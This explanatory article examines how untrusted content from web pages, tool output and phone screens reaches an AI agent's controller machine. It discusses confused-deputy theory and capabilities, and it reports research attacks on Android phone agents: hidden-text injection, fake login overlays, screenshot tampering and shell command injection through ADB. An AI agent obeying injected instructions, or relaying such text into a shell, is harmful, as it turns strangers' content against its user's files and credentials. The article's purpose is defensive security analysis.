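# How untrusted content reaches the machine that controls an AI agent

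## What is an agent's orchestrator, and how does untrusted content reach it?

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it read files, open web pages, run commands or tap buttons on a phone to finish a task a person has set. The model itself only takes in text and images and puts out text. A separate, ordinary program called the orchestrator, also known as a harness or runtime, reads that text, carries out the action it specifies and passes the result back to the model. The orchestrator runs on a computer called the controller machine, or host. The agent's environment is whatever it observes and acts on.

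The orchestrator and the environment seldom have equal privileges. The orchestrator often runs on someone's laptop, with access to that person's files and passwords, while the environment may be a web page that anyone can write. The agent is useful only if content from the environment keeps reaching the orchestrator's machine, which is a security problem because some of that content can trigger actions there with the orchestrator's privileges.

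### One turn of the loop

The orchestrator is easy to distinguish from the device it controls when a PC operates an Android phone over a cable or Wi-Fi. *(A)I Sees What You Don't* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) examines five open-source agents of this type and describes their shared workflow. The user types a task on the PC, such as looking up the schedule of the Nozomi 1 train from Tokyo to Osaka. The orchestrator stores the task and requests a screenshot from the phone over the Android Debug Bridge (ADB), a developer interface that works only when USB or wireless debugging is on. The phone sends back the image. Some agents also fetch a structured list of the buttons and text fields.

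Next, the orchestrator draws numbered boxes on the screenshot around the elements the agent could tap. It sends the screenshot, the task and a record of earlier actions to a model that can read images. The model returns short structured text that names an action and its target, such as tapping element 3 or typing a word. The orchestrator parses this text, converts it into touch coordinates, a key press or a string of characters, and sends the command to the phone. The screen changes, and the loop starts over with a new screenshot. The loop ends when the model signals that the task is complete, when an error stops it, or after a set number of rounds.

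Coding agents run the same loop with files and command output in place of screenshots. Bolin (2026) explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* that the model in OpenAI's Codex either gives a final answer or requests a tool call. The orchestrator executes the call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. Each new prompt contains the whole previous one, so a paragraph the agent read early on remains there for every later decision, at least until the orchestrator condenses the conversation to save space. Each message in the prompt also has a role (system, developer, user or assistant, from highest to lowest priority). Models learn in training to give the higher roles more weight, but nothing outside the model enforces the ranking.

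### What sits on each side

Nearly anyone can put text on a phone's screen, through messages, notifications, adverts, web pages and apps from many developers. A screenshot combines all this text into one image. Nearly anyone can also add text to an inbox, a code repository or a page of search results.

*Agentao* (2026), which describes a runtime for policing an agent's tool calls, lists the assets on the controller's side: local files, credentials, environment variables (settings that often contain secret keys), the agent's stored memory, the outside services it can reach and the audit logs. A PC also has a shell, the program that interprets typed commands, and anyone who can give it commands can reach much of that list. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026), an audit of agents that people install on their own computers, notes that such agents run with the full privileges of whoever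 starts them. So do all their internal parts: the parser that reads the model's reply, the dispatcher that launches tools and the component that writes to memory. No internal boundary contains a fault in any of these parts, so it can affect anything the user has permission to access.

Security people call it privilege escalation when an outsider gains this kind of power. *Privilege Escalation*, an entry in the reference works on attacks and defences maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, covers the techniques adversaries use to gain higher-level permissions. In the textbook case, an ordinary account gains an administrator's permissions. In *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents*, Kim, Choi and Lee (2025) describe an attacker who can reach a user's private data, or trigger actions that need the user's permission, just by supplying data through the agent's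 tools, without changing any account's permissions. They trace the problem to agents that operate as a single principal (one identity with one set of permissions) and can call any tool at any time, even just after reading a stranger's text. They point out that browser engineers follow a rule that a component may combine at most two of three things: untrusted data, unsafe implementation and high privilege.

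A trust boundary should separate the two sides. *CWE-501*, an entry in MITRE's public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes it as a line through a program, with untrusted data on one side and data assumed to be trustworthy on the other. Validation lets data cross safely. A program violates the boundary when it mixes both kinds of data in one structure, which makes it easier for programmers to trust data that nobody has checked. By that standard, an agent's prompt is a violation by design, because it puts the developer's rules, the user's task and a stranger's web page in one sequence of text. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the ways into agent systems, draws one boundary where outside content enters the model's context and another where the model's output reaches anything that can execute it. It treats the model as an "untrusted code generator" at the second boundary.

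### A stray ampersand

Suppose a user asks the phone agent to type "Tom & Jerry" into a search box. No attacker is involved. The model correctly reads the screen and replies that the agent should type Tom & Jerry. A carelessly written orchestrator then appends that text to a command for the phone and passes the whole line to the PC's shell.

A shell treats a bare ampersand as an operator. In Bash, a common shell on Linux, it runs the command before it in the background and the shell moves on to whatever follows, as GNU's *Lists of Commands* explains. On Windows it also makes the system run another program, according to MITRE's *CWE-78*, and Microsoft tells users to put quotation marks around it. So only "Tom" reaches the phone's search box, and the shell on the PC tries to run a program called Jerry. Most PCs have no such program, so the shell reports an error.

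This is command injection without an attacker. MITRE's *CWE-77* gives three typical conditions: data enters from an untrusted source, the data becomes part of a string that the application executes as a command, and the execution gives an attacker a privilege they would not otherwise have. The Tom & Jerry example meets only the second. If the words come instead from a stranger's text on the phone's screen, the other two can also hold, and Zhang and colleagues used this to run a program on the PC with four of their five agents. A long-established, dependable fix, recommended by MITRE, is to replace any function that passes the shell one long string with one that takes each argument separately, so the host doesn't need to interpret an ampersand inside an argument.

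Prompt injection looks like the same mistake made in English. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C, one of the centre's technical directors, defines prompt injection as developers joining their own instructions to untrusted content in a single prompt, then treating the model's response as if a robust boundary separated the two. In his example, a recruiter's screening tool reads a CV that contains a hidden request for approval. The attack is called indirect prompt injection when the attacker has no direct access to the system and plants the text somewhere the system will later read it. The *Technical Blog* of NIST, the American standards institute, uses "agent hijacking" for the type that leads an agent to take harmful actions.

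Sources disagree about how closely prompt injection resembles other injection attacks, such as command injection. MITRE's entry attributes prompt injection to the way a program constructs the prompt, which suggests that constructing it better might fix the problem. Kim and colleagues compare it to code injection, which processors resist by refusing to execute memory marked as data, but they add that language models inherently lack any such separation. David C argues this most strongly, pointing out that a database engine treats queries and values as different things, so a programmer can keep them apart permanently, whereas a model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from everything before it. He says it helps to mark untrusted passages and to train the model to discount them, but that both methods impose a distinction the underlying technology doesn't have. If he is right,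 designers have to contain the risk of prompt injection, because they can't eliminate it the way a programmer can fix a command injection flaw.

### Three routes back to the controller

Published attacks on controller machines go by many names. They fall roughly into three groups, called here steering, relay and direct contact, based on what turned a piece of content into an action on the host. Grouping them this way helps identify the trust that someone misplaced. The groups are a convenience, not a standard taxonomy, and a real attack may fall into more than one.

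In steering, the content changes what the model chooses to do, and the orchestrator then uses authority it legitimately has. Kim and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a summary of the news. The agent's search returns a page with a hidden instruction to delete the user's files, and the agent calls its shell tool to delete them. The text doesn't have to address the agent. In another of their examples, the user asks the agent to find and install a program, and the agent follows an impostor's installation guide because following a guide was the task. In both cases, the host software parses everything correctly. Steering invites comparison with the confused deputy, a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

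In a relay, the model copies text from the environment into its reply, and software on the host treats that text as code, as part of a command, or as a file path that leads outside the intended folder. This can happen without the model making a bad decision. Tom & Jerry was an accidental relay. A November 2026 vulnerability record in the database of CIRCL, Luxembourg's incident-response centre, describes a more serious one in Kiro Web, a coding service from Amazon's cloud division AWS. When the agent repeated crafted content back to the user, commands could run in the subscriber's hosted development environment. The flaw was in how the service handled markup, and it appeared with certain models. The record mentions no exploitation, and AWS fixed the service without customers having to do anything.

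Direct contact bypasses the model's decision. The content reaches a program on the controller machine that accepts requests, such as a local service that trusts every connection from the same computer. The agent only makes this contact possible, by opening a page or connecting a device.

These three problems need different fixes. If the model never followed instructions in untrusted content, attackers couldn't steer it, but it could still copy an ampersand into a shell command. Handling arguments flawlessly would keep untrusted content from being relayed into the shell, but it wouldn't stop an agent from deleting files because a web page asked it to. Neither fix would protect a local service that accepts requests from anyone.

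A file can delay any of these. The agent saves or copies something that takes effect only later, when another program opens it, perhaps after people have forgotten that it came from outside. The vulnerability database GCVE records an example in versions of Eclipse Theia, a platform for building code editors, before 1.71.0. Template files in a malicious repository could replace the AI assistant's system instructions, but only once somebody opened the folder as a workspace. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) describes a related problem, in which the orchestrator stores text from a tool's output as lasting system-level policy. The model then obeys the text without mistaking its role, because the orchestrator has given it a higher one.

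### Why none of this breaks the sandbox

The definitions collected in NIST's *Sandbox* describe a sandbox as a restricted, controlled environment that keeps potentially malicious software away from system resources it isn't authorized to use. To break out of one, an attacker needs a flaw in the isolation itself, for example in the operating system's kernel or in the software that runs a virtual machine. Steering, relay and direct contact can all succeed without such a flaw, because the content leaves through intentional channels: screenshots, tool output, copied files and open ports. If all such channels were closed, the agent couldn't see the results of its own work.

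*Sandlock* (2026) presents a new Linux sandbox for agents' code, but its threat model attributes a growing class of agent failures to untrusted data rather than untrusted code. According to the paper, the danger arises when a single context combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. It proposes splitting the task into stages, so that the stage that reads untrusted content has no network access and the stage with network access never receives that content.

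An agent described as sandboxed may still have tools that run outside the sandbox. In Codex, Bolin explains, the sandbox applies only to the built-in shell tool. Tools provided through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools and data, run outside it and have to enforce their own limits.

### The usual attacker

Most of this research assumes an adversary who, in the words of *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), "controls content, not code". This attacker can write a web page, an email, a support ticket or a product description, but cannot alter the orchestrator, the tools or the rules that govern them. The paper assumes that injection will sometimes succeed and examines whether the software then carries out the model's compromised reply. In a wider survey, *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*,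 Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) call this attacker the external-content adversary and list six others, including insiders, people who tamper with software packages and people who poison training data.

Zhang and colleagues assume a slightly stronger attacker, who has an ordinary app on the victim's phone. The app has no root access (full control of the device) and cannot modify Android, the agent or the model's service, and some of the attacks work only if the user has granted the app particular permissions. The attacker controls code on the phone but not on the PC, which still receives whatever the app draws on the screen only as content.

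*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) makes a harsher assumption, that the model in the cloud may itself be hostile and may even cooperate fully with the attacker. The only trusted parts are a compiler, a library, the runtime that executes checked code and, optionally, a second model on the user's own machine. A design that is secure under this assumption also protects against a model steered by a web page, because a harmful request looks the same to the host whether it originated with the model or the page.

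## What is a confused deputy, and is an AI agent one?

When a model's reply contains a request to delete a file, the orchestrator has no indication of who wanted the file deleted. Operating-system designers faced a version of this problem long before language models existed. It is named after Norm Hardy's short 1988 article *The Confused Deputy*, and many writers on agent security now apply the name to AI agents. A deputy is a program that acts for someone else but also has authority of its own, and it is confused when it uses that authority for the wrong party. Whether the name fits AI agents matters in practice because Hardy's problem has a known solution.

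### The compiler and the billing file

Hardy calls the story "nearly true", with inessential details changed. It happened about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run. The compiler was in a system directory called SYSX, and customers could name a file to receive its optional debugging output.

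The company also wanted to know which features of the programming language people used, so its staff made the compiler record statistics in a file called STAT, which was also in SYSX. Customers weren't allowed to write there, so the staff gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in its own directory.

SYSX also held BILL, the file with the billing information. One customer learned the file's name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. When the compiler tried to open BILL for writing, the operating system allowed it because the compiler had a licence for SYSX. The debugging output overwrote Tymshare's billing information.

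Hardy points out that the code for the debugging file was correct when its author wrote it, and became wrong only when somebody added the licence for another purpose. The same thing can happen to an agent. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) warns that an agent approved to read a calendar may later gain access to email, files or payments without anyone deploying new code.

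### Why another permission check would not have helped

The operating system did check whether the compiler was allowed to write to BILL, and it was. The relevant permission was the customer's, but nothing in the request showed that the compiler was acting for the customer at that moment. In Hardy's words, the compiler "serves two masters". It had one authority from the customer and another from its licence, and no way to specify which to use for each file.

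Hardy considers making the compiler inspect the file name and finds a problem with every version. If it refused names in other directories, it would block a useful feature. The compiler's author couldn't have made it refuse names in SYSX, because that directory name didn't exist yet, and the check might also have blocked people entitled to write there. If it refused only BILL, the other sensitive files in SYSX would remain exposed, and someone would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared.

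Tymshare then added a system call that let a program "switch hats", meaning choose one of its two authorities before opening a file. A request to open BILL on the customer's authority would now properly fail. But some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and files weren't the only things that needed protection. The rules for opening a file also kept growing, and the last time Hardy wrote them down, they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

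Two principles from Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) help locate the failure. Least privilege means that every program and user should operate with only the privileges the job requires. Complete mediation means that the system checks that every access to every object is authorized.

Tymshare's compiler violated least privilege because it could write to every file in SYSX but needed to write to only one, its statistics file, STAT. Limiting its permission to STAT would have protected the billing records. But it wouldn't have solved the confused deputy problem, because a customer could still have named STAT as the debugging file and destroyed the statistics. Hardy points out that any solution without capabilities has to protect STAT too.

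Tymshare's system satisfied complete mediation in the literal sense, because the operating system checked the request to open BILL. But Saltzer and Schroeder add that the principle requires a foolproof way to identify the source of every request, and the system identified only the compiler, not the customer using it. An orchestrator that checks only whether its agent may use a tool likewise fails to identify who is behind the request. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* argues partly on this basis for per-call authorization, a check outside the model on each tool call and its exact arguments.

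### Joining the name to the permission

Hardy's solution was the capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as "an unforgeable ticket" that proves its presenter may access the object it names. The compiler would use its own capability to write the statistics to STAT, and a second capability, supplied by the customer, to write the debugging output to the customer's chosen file. A customer with no right to write to BILL would have no capability to give the compiler for that file, and typing its name wouldn't help because the compiler would no longer use names to access files. A capability combines the file's name with the permission to access it, whereas at Tymshare the customer had supplied the name and the compiler had supplied the permission.

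The usual alternative is an access control list, which records who may use a given object. A program asks for a file by name, and the system grants or refuses the request according to the account the program runs under. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) uses the term ambient authority for authority that a program exercises without selecting it. The paper compares this to a world where doors have no keys and open for anyone who is allowed through. Unix file permissions work this way, and so does an orchestrator that runs under its user's account. When the model writes a shell command to delete a file, the command doesn't have to specify which authority permits the deletion.

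Miller and colleagues dispute the view, held by many people in computer security, that lists and capabilities are equivalent. Both seem to store the same table, with a row for each program or user and a column for each resource. Lists store it by column, and capability systems store it by row. But the table is a snapshot, they argue, and leaves out how rights change over time and how a program refers to a resource. With lists, a program needs a separate name for the resource, and that name can come from someone who has no right to use the resource.

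Critics of capabilities mainly complained that nobody could control how they spread or take them back. In 1984, W. E. Boebert described a system with a secret level and a public level. A public program saves its write capability in public memory, and a secret program reads it and uses it to copy secrets down to the public level. Miller and colleagues reply that this attack works only if capabilities can travel wherever ordinary data can, and that nearly all capability systems keep the two separate. An owner who may want to revoke access later can hand out access to an intermediary that forwards requests, then stop the forwarding.

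Jerry Leichter admired *Capability Myths Demolished* but called it a polemic that "cheats a bit" by answering complaints with extensions to the basic model. Bill Frantz (2015) quotes him in a mailing-list post of the same title and concedes "an overtone of annoyance". Leichter's complaint applies less to the forwarding scheme, which Miller and colleagues trace back to 1974.

### Attacks that capabilities let through

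In 2016, Rajani, Garg and Rezk raised a more serious objection in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*. They define a program as free of confused deputy attacks if, for every protected item the attacker wants to change, the attacker either has no influence over its final value or could have written that value directly. They then test capability rules in a small model programming language.

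The rules stop the attack on the compiler because they prevent the attacker from obtaining the capability it would need to pass on. They don't stop attacks in which the deputy already holds the capability and the attacker only influences how the deputy uses it. In one example, the deputy copies a value supplied by the attacker into a protected location. The authors compare this to SQL injection, in which a web server passes hostile text to a database. In another example, the deputy writes either 41 or 42 to a protected location, depending on a condition that the attacker controls. The attacker doesn't name the target in either case.

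Rajani and colleagues prove that capabilities stop all the attacks in their model if privileged code never holds a capability to anything the attacker wants to change. They admit that this restriction makes the language useless for almost all practical purposes. Their alternative is provenance tracking, which labels each value according to the least trusted party that influenced it and blocks the program from writing the value anywhere that party couldn't write. If the labels also record the influence of conditions, such as the one that chose between 41 and 42, this stops every attack in the model, but it has more runtime overhead than tracking copied values alone.

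Strict tracking would also block influence that everyone wants, such as the effect of a customer's source code on the customer's bill. The paper therefore lets a programmer endorse a section of code, declaring that it is meant to act on an outsider's input. *Type-Confusion Security* (2026), which studies confused deputies in programs that exchange digital tokens, also favours tracking the flow of information and considers it less error-prone than capabilities.

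The choice between 41 and 42 is a small-scale version of steering, in which a stranger's text influences which of its existing tools an agent uses.

### The dispute over the term

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, reserve "confused deputy" for a case close to Hardy's. Let R be the set of permitted accesses. An attack occurs when the agent accesses a target for which

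(user, target) ∉ R, but (agent, target) ∈ R.

The user must be authenticated, meaning the system has verified who they are. In the paper's example, an employee asks an agent to show everyone's salaries. The employee can't access the personnel database, but the agent can, and it answers. Text planted in a web page belongs to a separate category, indirect prompt injection, which requires an instruction from an unauthenticated source and an action that doesn't serve the user's objective.

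*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) splits the definition into four conditions: a user lacks a privilege, the deputy has it, the user sends the deputy a request, and the deputy exercises the privilege as a result. The case of Hardy's customer meets all four. When a stranger's web page leads an agent to delete files, the stranger lacks the privilege, the agent has it, and the deletion results from the stranger's text. Whether the stranger sent a request is debatable, since they only published a page, and much of the disagreement about the term is about this condition.

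Other writers count the page as a request. David C suggests treating prompt injection as the exploitation of an "inherently confusable deputy". In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) call an agent a confused deputy whenever injected content manipulates it into serving an attacker's goal: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." (Both work for VotalAI, which sells a product for governing agents.) *Silent Egress* (2026) also uses the term for an agent misled by a web page, but acknowledges that in traditional cases it is unclear which party the deputy serves, whereas here it is unclear what that party intended.

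*Approval Laundering* (2026) stretches the term "confused deputy" further, to coding agents whose orchestrator does more than its operator approved, even when no content was injected and the model isn't malicious. The paper calls this a framing analogy. Used this broadly, the term covers almost any agent that exceeds its instructions and no longer identifies a particular fault.

The narrow definition offers a clear test and an obvious fix, which is to run each request with the user's permissions. That fix does little for an agent on someone's own laptop, where the user is already allowed to do everything the agent can. In Kim and colleagues' example from the previous section, a news page led an agent to delete its user's files. Under the narrow definition, the agent is not a confused deputy because the user is allowed to delete those files, even though the page's author is not. Explaining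 how outside content gains the orchestrator's power requires comparing the agent's permissions with those of whoever caused the action, which favours the broader definition.

One of Siu and colleagues' examples supports the same conclusion. A cooking agent is ordering ingredients when it finds text on a recipe site telling it to pay with a particular card. Siu and colleagues consider this a violation, since only the user should choose the card. By their definitions it isn't indirect prompt injection, because paying serves the user's objective, and it isn't a confused deputy attack if the user is allowed to use the card. Even the source check in their final formula would allow it, since that check exempts any outside instruction that serves the objective. Yet the example closely resembles Hardy's story, because an outsider names the thing to use and the agent supplies the authority to use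 it. Hardy's remedy would also work here. If the user gave the agent a capability to one card, the text on the recipe site couldn't select another.

### How an agent differs from a compiler

Surapani and colleagues list three differences between the agent and the operating-system case:

- **How the deputy decides.** A compiler follows fixed code. A model's decision depends on its prompt and is probabilistic, so an agent that resists an attack in one test may give way in the next.
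- **Where the authority comes from.** Hardy's compiler had two sources of authority on one machine. An agent's authority passes between people, operators, software and outside services, and may pass through other agents along the way.
- **How the hostile request arrives.** Hardy's customer gave the compiler a file name through the normal interface. An agent's attacker can put the request in a document, an email or a tool's response, where it looks like any other content.

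Their worked example combines all three. A user authorizes an agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox. One message contains a request for payment. The agent passes the request to a second agent that handles finance, without recording that the original task only involved reading. The payment service receives a valid credential and pays. It can verify who is calling, but it can't determine that the request began with a stranger's email.

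Capabilities could stop this. If the user's request carried only the right to read the inbox, and the finance agent could act only on the rights that came with the request, it could not make the payment. *Beyond Proof of Possession* (2026) generalizes this into a rule that each later step may use only the authority that came with the original request. The paper accepts that capabilities settle the classical case of a single call, but adds the rule because a program that works through many steps may hold several unrelated authorities at once.

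Surapani and colleagues claim that the confused deputy "cannot arise" under a strict capability discipline, in which each component can use only the authority that comes with the references it holds. Rajani and colleagues' proof shows that this claim is too strong, because some attacks succeed even when the outsider names no target. Surapani and colleagues also note that a capability for a whole email service still grants too much authority, and they found no agent framework that enforces the discipline throughout.

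### When the agent has the right authority

Narrower capabilities don't remove the problem entirely. Suppose a user asks an agent to answer a customer's question about an invoice, and the agent can only read that customer's account file and reply to that customer. The customer could write an email that gets the model to paste the company's private notes from the file into the reply. The agent would then leak the notes even though it was authorized both to read the file and to write to the customer.

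Hardy's repaired compiler doesn't have this weakness, because its code fixes the purpose of each capability. It writes statistics to one file and debugging output to the other, whatever the customer types. Miller and colleagues stress that a deputy must keep track of the purpose of each authority it holds, and they acknowledge that removing ambient authority doesn't guarantee this. In an agent, the model does much of this tracking, and the text it reads can change what it uses an authority for. Capabilities limit what the model can reach when this happens, but they don't make it less likely to happen.

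Dantuluri and Sundi simulated 2,000 cases in which an attacker controls a sub-agent. When agents passed along one broad credential, the attacker could reach all 8,100 actions in the environment. When a system narrowed the authority at each handover, the attacker could reach an average of 1.5 actions, which was exactly the task the sub-agent had been given. The attacker can still influence how that task is done, so if the task is to send an email, the attacker can influence the email.

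Provenance tracking follows influence as well as possession, but it doesn't easily close the gap because a model mixes everything in its prompt, and nobody can reliably tell which passage led to which action. Siu and colleagues' framework includes a function that identifies the responsible passages, but they describe it as an ideal that real systems can only approximate. A cautious tracker would have to treat everything the agent does after reading a stranger's page as influenced by the stranger.

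David C quotes a rule along these lines from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from a party, its privileges drop to that party's. A web page couldn't get an agent that strictly followed this rule to delete its user's files, but the agent also couldn't read a stranger's email and then add a meeting to its user's calendar. To allow that, a designer has to decide in advance which kinds of outside influence are acceptable, much as Rajani and colleagues' programmer endorses the code that calculates the bill.

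### Which routes are confused deputies?

Of the three routes back to the controller machine, direct contact is often the closest to Hardy's case. Rajani and colleagues count cross-site request forgery among the common confused deputy attacks. In that attack, a web page makes a visitor's browser send a request that another site accepts as the visitor's own. A local service that trusts every connection from the same computer is open to a similar attack. A web page can give the agent's browser the service's address, and the service trusts the browser's request because it comes from the same machine. The researchers who found AutoJack, an attack in which a web page reaches services on the computer where the agent runs, call the agent a confused deputy. If a service accepts commands from anyone on the network, however, an attacker doesn't need a deputy, and the fault is a missing check on who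 is sending the commands.

Steering fits the broader definition of a confused deputy. Hardy's analysis explains why the damage can be so large and how narrower authority reduces it, but not why the model treated the text as true.

Most relays, like the one with "Tom & Jerry", are plain parsing errors. Rajani and colleagues' definition is broad enough to cover hostile versions of them, as their comparison with SQL injection shows, but calling them confused deputies doesn't help to fix them. Passing the arguments separately does help. Reducing the shell's permissions would limit the damage, but the shell would still misread the ampersand.

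File paths are the exception. If a model copies a path from a web page and the host writes to a file outside the intended folder, the host may have parsed the path correctly, as Tymshare's operating system did with the name BILL. The host has used its own permission to write to a file that an outsider chose. Giving the file-writing tool a capability to only the intended folder would prevent this.

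## How can text on a phone's screen run commands on the computer that controls it?

In four of the five phone agents that Zhang and colleagues tested, the "Tom & Jerry" mistake let text on the phone's screen start a program on the PC. The agents' developers had turned ADB, a debugging tool, into a permanent control channel and trusted the text that came back through it. An attacker therefore didn't need to break Android's isolation between apps or find a bug in ADB.

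### A debugging tool as permanent plumbing

ADB is Android's official tool for working on a phone from a computer. Developers can use it to install and debug apps, copy files and use the phone's Linux shell. *Android on PC* (Xu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) explains that a client connects over USB or a network to a background program on the phone, which carries out the client's requests. Because ADB can bypass many of Android's security checks, the phone's owner must first turn on developer mode, allow debugging and confirm the connection. ADB's shell also normally runs as a restricted user instead of root.

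Phone agents use ADB because Android has no dedicated interface for outside agents to operate other apps. Assistants that manufacturers build into their phones, such as Samsung's Bixby, have privileged access to the system. Independent developers don't get that access, but ADB lets their agents take screenshots, tap and type. App developers had already used ADB to get around similar limits. According to a master's thesis, *Analyzing Use of High Privileges on Android* (2018), Android reserved the permission to capture the screen for privileged apps, so many ordinary apps in Google's store relied on ADB to take screenshots, record the screen or make backups.

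A developer can connect ADB to a test phone for a short session and then turn it off. An agent needs the connection whenever it works, often on a personal phone full of other companies' apps. ADB's safeguards only restrict who may control the phone. They don't check the data it sends back, because someone debugging their own app has little reason to distrust that data. An agent's orchestrator routinely handles text from strangers, so it also needs protection from what the phone sends.

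### Seven attacks by one app

Zhang and colleagues built all their attacks into a single Android app. They ran it on two unrooted phones, running Android 14 and 15, connected to a Windows 11 laptop. The agents were AppAgent, AppAgentX, Mobile-Agent-v3, Open-AutoGLM and MobA, which together had more than 37,000 stars (users' bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub. The researchers tried each attack 20 times on each agent.

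Three of the attacks change what the agent sees. A conventional app waits for a person to look at the screen and respond, so text that nobody can see has no effect. An agent's model receives every pixel of the screenshot, including very faint text and the corners that the phone's rounded display hides. It also can't tell a real login page from a copy that another app has drawn over it.

The other four attacks use channels that the agents' developers left unprotected. Some agents save screenshots where other apps can change them. Some send the text they type as a broadcast, an Android message that any app can register to receive. Android's accessibility services, which exist for tools such as screen readers, can also pass typed text to a malicious app. The fourth attack is the command injection on the PC.

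| Attack | Permission the app needs | Result in 20 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Faint text across the screen | Drawing over other apps | Six models read it in 18 to 20 trials |
| Text behind rounded corners | Drawing over other apps | All five agents read it |
| Fake login page | Accessibility service | All five agents entered the password in every trial |
| Changing a saved screenshot | Access to shared storage | 19 or 20 successes with four agents; MobA saves no file |
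| Receiving broadcasts of typed text | None | 20 successes with three agents; the other two don't use broadcasts |
| Reading typed text through accessibility | Accessibility service | 20 successes with all five agents |
| Running a command on the PC | Depends on how the text reaches the model | 20 successes with four agents; Open-AutoGLM escaped |

### How the text reached the PC's shell

To type a word on the phone, the four vulnerable agents added it to the command that launches ADB and passed that command to the PC's shell. The shell interpreted the word before ADB started, so any special character in it took effect on the PC.

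The test command opened the Windows calculator in all 20 trials with each of the four agents. Android's permissions wouldn't limit a hostile program started this way, because it would run on the computer, not the phone.

The developers mistakenly trusted the model's reply as plain text for a search box or a chat window, although the model might have copied it from a screen where strangers can write. Zhang and colleagues compare the model's role to optical character recognition, since it reads and transcribes text. A model that transcribes more accurately will also copy special characters more accurately.

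The researchers demonstrated the full attack on AppAgent while it carried out a request to send a WeChat message. Faint text first led the agent to wait longer between screenshots. The app used the extra time to change a saved screenshot so that it showed a request for a different message. The model copied that message, and the PC's shell ran the command inside it. The command only wrote a small file.

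### Two agents that partly escaped

Open-AutoGLM and MobA each resisted one attack because of how their developers had built them, which makes them useful natural experiments.

The command injection failed only on Open-AutoGLM, which converts text to Base64 before putting it in the command. Base64 uses only letters, digits and a few symbols that are harmless there, so no special character from the model reaches the PC's command line. A keyboard app on the phone then decodes and types the text.

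Zhang and colleagues credit the encoding, but the code they reprint shows a second difference. Open-AutoGLM passes each part of the command to ADB as a separate argument and doesn't call the PC's shell. This is the standard fix for command injection, and it would have protected the PC even without the encoding. The comparison therefore shows that an agent can type on a phone without exposing the PC, but it doesn't show that encoding made the difference. Encoding may still be useful on the phone, because ADB passes the line to the phone's own shell, which also gives some characters special meanings.

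Anyone can decode Base64, so it doesn't keep the text secret. Open-AutoGLM delivers the encoded text by broadcast, and the malicious app captured it in all 20 trials without any permission. MobA and Mobile-Agent-v3 use broadcasts only for characters that ADB's own typing command can't handle, such as those in a Chinese name, so the researchers chose a task that included such characters. AppAgent and AppAgentX never use broadcasts, which protected them from this eavesdropping, but they use the direct typing command that exposed the PC.

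MobA resisted the attack on screenshots. The other four agents take a screenshot in two steps. The phone saves the image in shared storage, and then ADB copies it to the PC. The gap between the steps averaged about a fifth of a second, and Mobile-Agent-v3 deliberately waited half a second. The file names were predictable, so an app with access to shared storage could change the image before ADB copied it. This is called a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, because something changes after a program checks it but before the program uses it.

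MobA streams the image directly to the PC, so there is no file on the phone to change. Zhang and colleagues call MobA immune in their text but list it as having "reduced feasibility" in their results. "Immune" seems the better description, at least for this version of the attack, which needs a file on the phone.

Streaming a screenshot protects it on its way to the PC, but the screen's contents can still be untrustworthy. MobA still read the hidden text and entered the password on the fake login page, and its PC ran the test command in every trial. An agent that combined MobA's screenshot streaming with Open-AutoGLM's argument handling would keep screen text out of the PC's shell, but it could still misjudge what the screen showed.

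A longer gap also remains between the screenshot and the tap that follows it, because the model needs time to reason. *Mind the Gap* (Qian, Qian and colleagues, 2026) measured this gap at about 4 to 15 seconds in six Android agents. A malicious app showed the agent a harmless button, then brought another app to the front while the model was working. The agent's tap landed on whatever was now in the button's position.

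The attack redirected single taps with a 100% success rate, and the app had none of the permissions that Android classes as dangerous, such as sending text messages or reading contacts. Making an agent reason for longer as a safety measure gave the attacker more time. None of these attacks reached a PC, but they show that streaming a screenshot closes the short gap and leaves another that is at least twenty times longer than the average Zhang and colleagues measured.

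### What the trials measured

The near-perfect scores for hidden text show that models could read it, not that they followed instructions in it. For faint text, Zhang and colleagues displayed a neutral sentence and counted a success when the model extracted it. They tested changed screenshots in a similar way. For text behind the rounded corners, they displayed an instruction but again counted only whether the agent recognized it. They describe their work as finding ways to deliver a prompt and treat writing a persuasive one as out of scope.

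The fake login page and the command injection are different, because they succeeded only if the agent typed something. The WeChat demonstration also shows that an agent can follow hidden text, but it is a single example and doesn't give a success rate. The published figures for command injection give one result per agent and don't compare the ways of showing the text to the model.

The claim that people can't see the text is also only partly tested. The researchers didn't test it on people, so for faint text they rely on earlier research into human vision. The text in the changed screenshots was about four times as opaque as the paper's upper limit for invisibility, and the researchers concede that close inspection could reveal it. They therefore also tried hiding content in small colour changes. The evidence is stronger for text in the screen's corners, because the phone's casing covers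 those pixels.

The paper is inconsistent about which permissions are needed to run commands on the PC. Its abstract describes command execution "even without any privilege permissions". According to the introduction, the combined attack needs only storage access, but the summary of the demonstration lists both storage access and drawing over other apps. The only attack that needs no permissions captures typed text and doesn't run commands.

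The storage-only version is plausible, since changing screenshots worked in 19 or 20 trials without the faint text that slowed the agent down. But access to shared storage is a broad permission. Drawing over other apps isn't a default permission either, and Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) exclude such overlays from their tests in *MobileProbe* because they consider them privileged. The demonstration is best described as an attack by an ordinary app that the user has granted two significant permissions.

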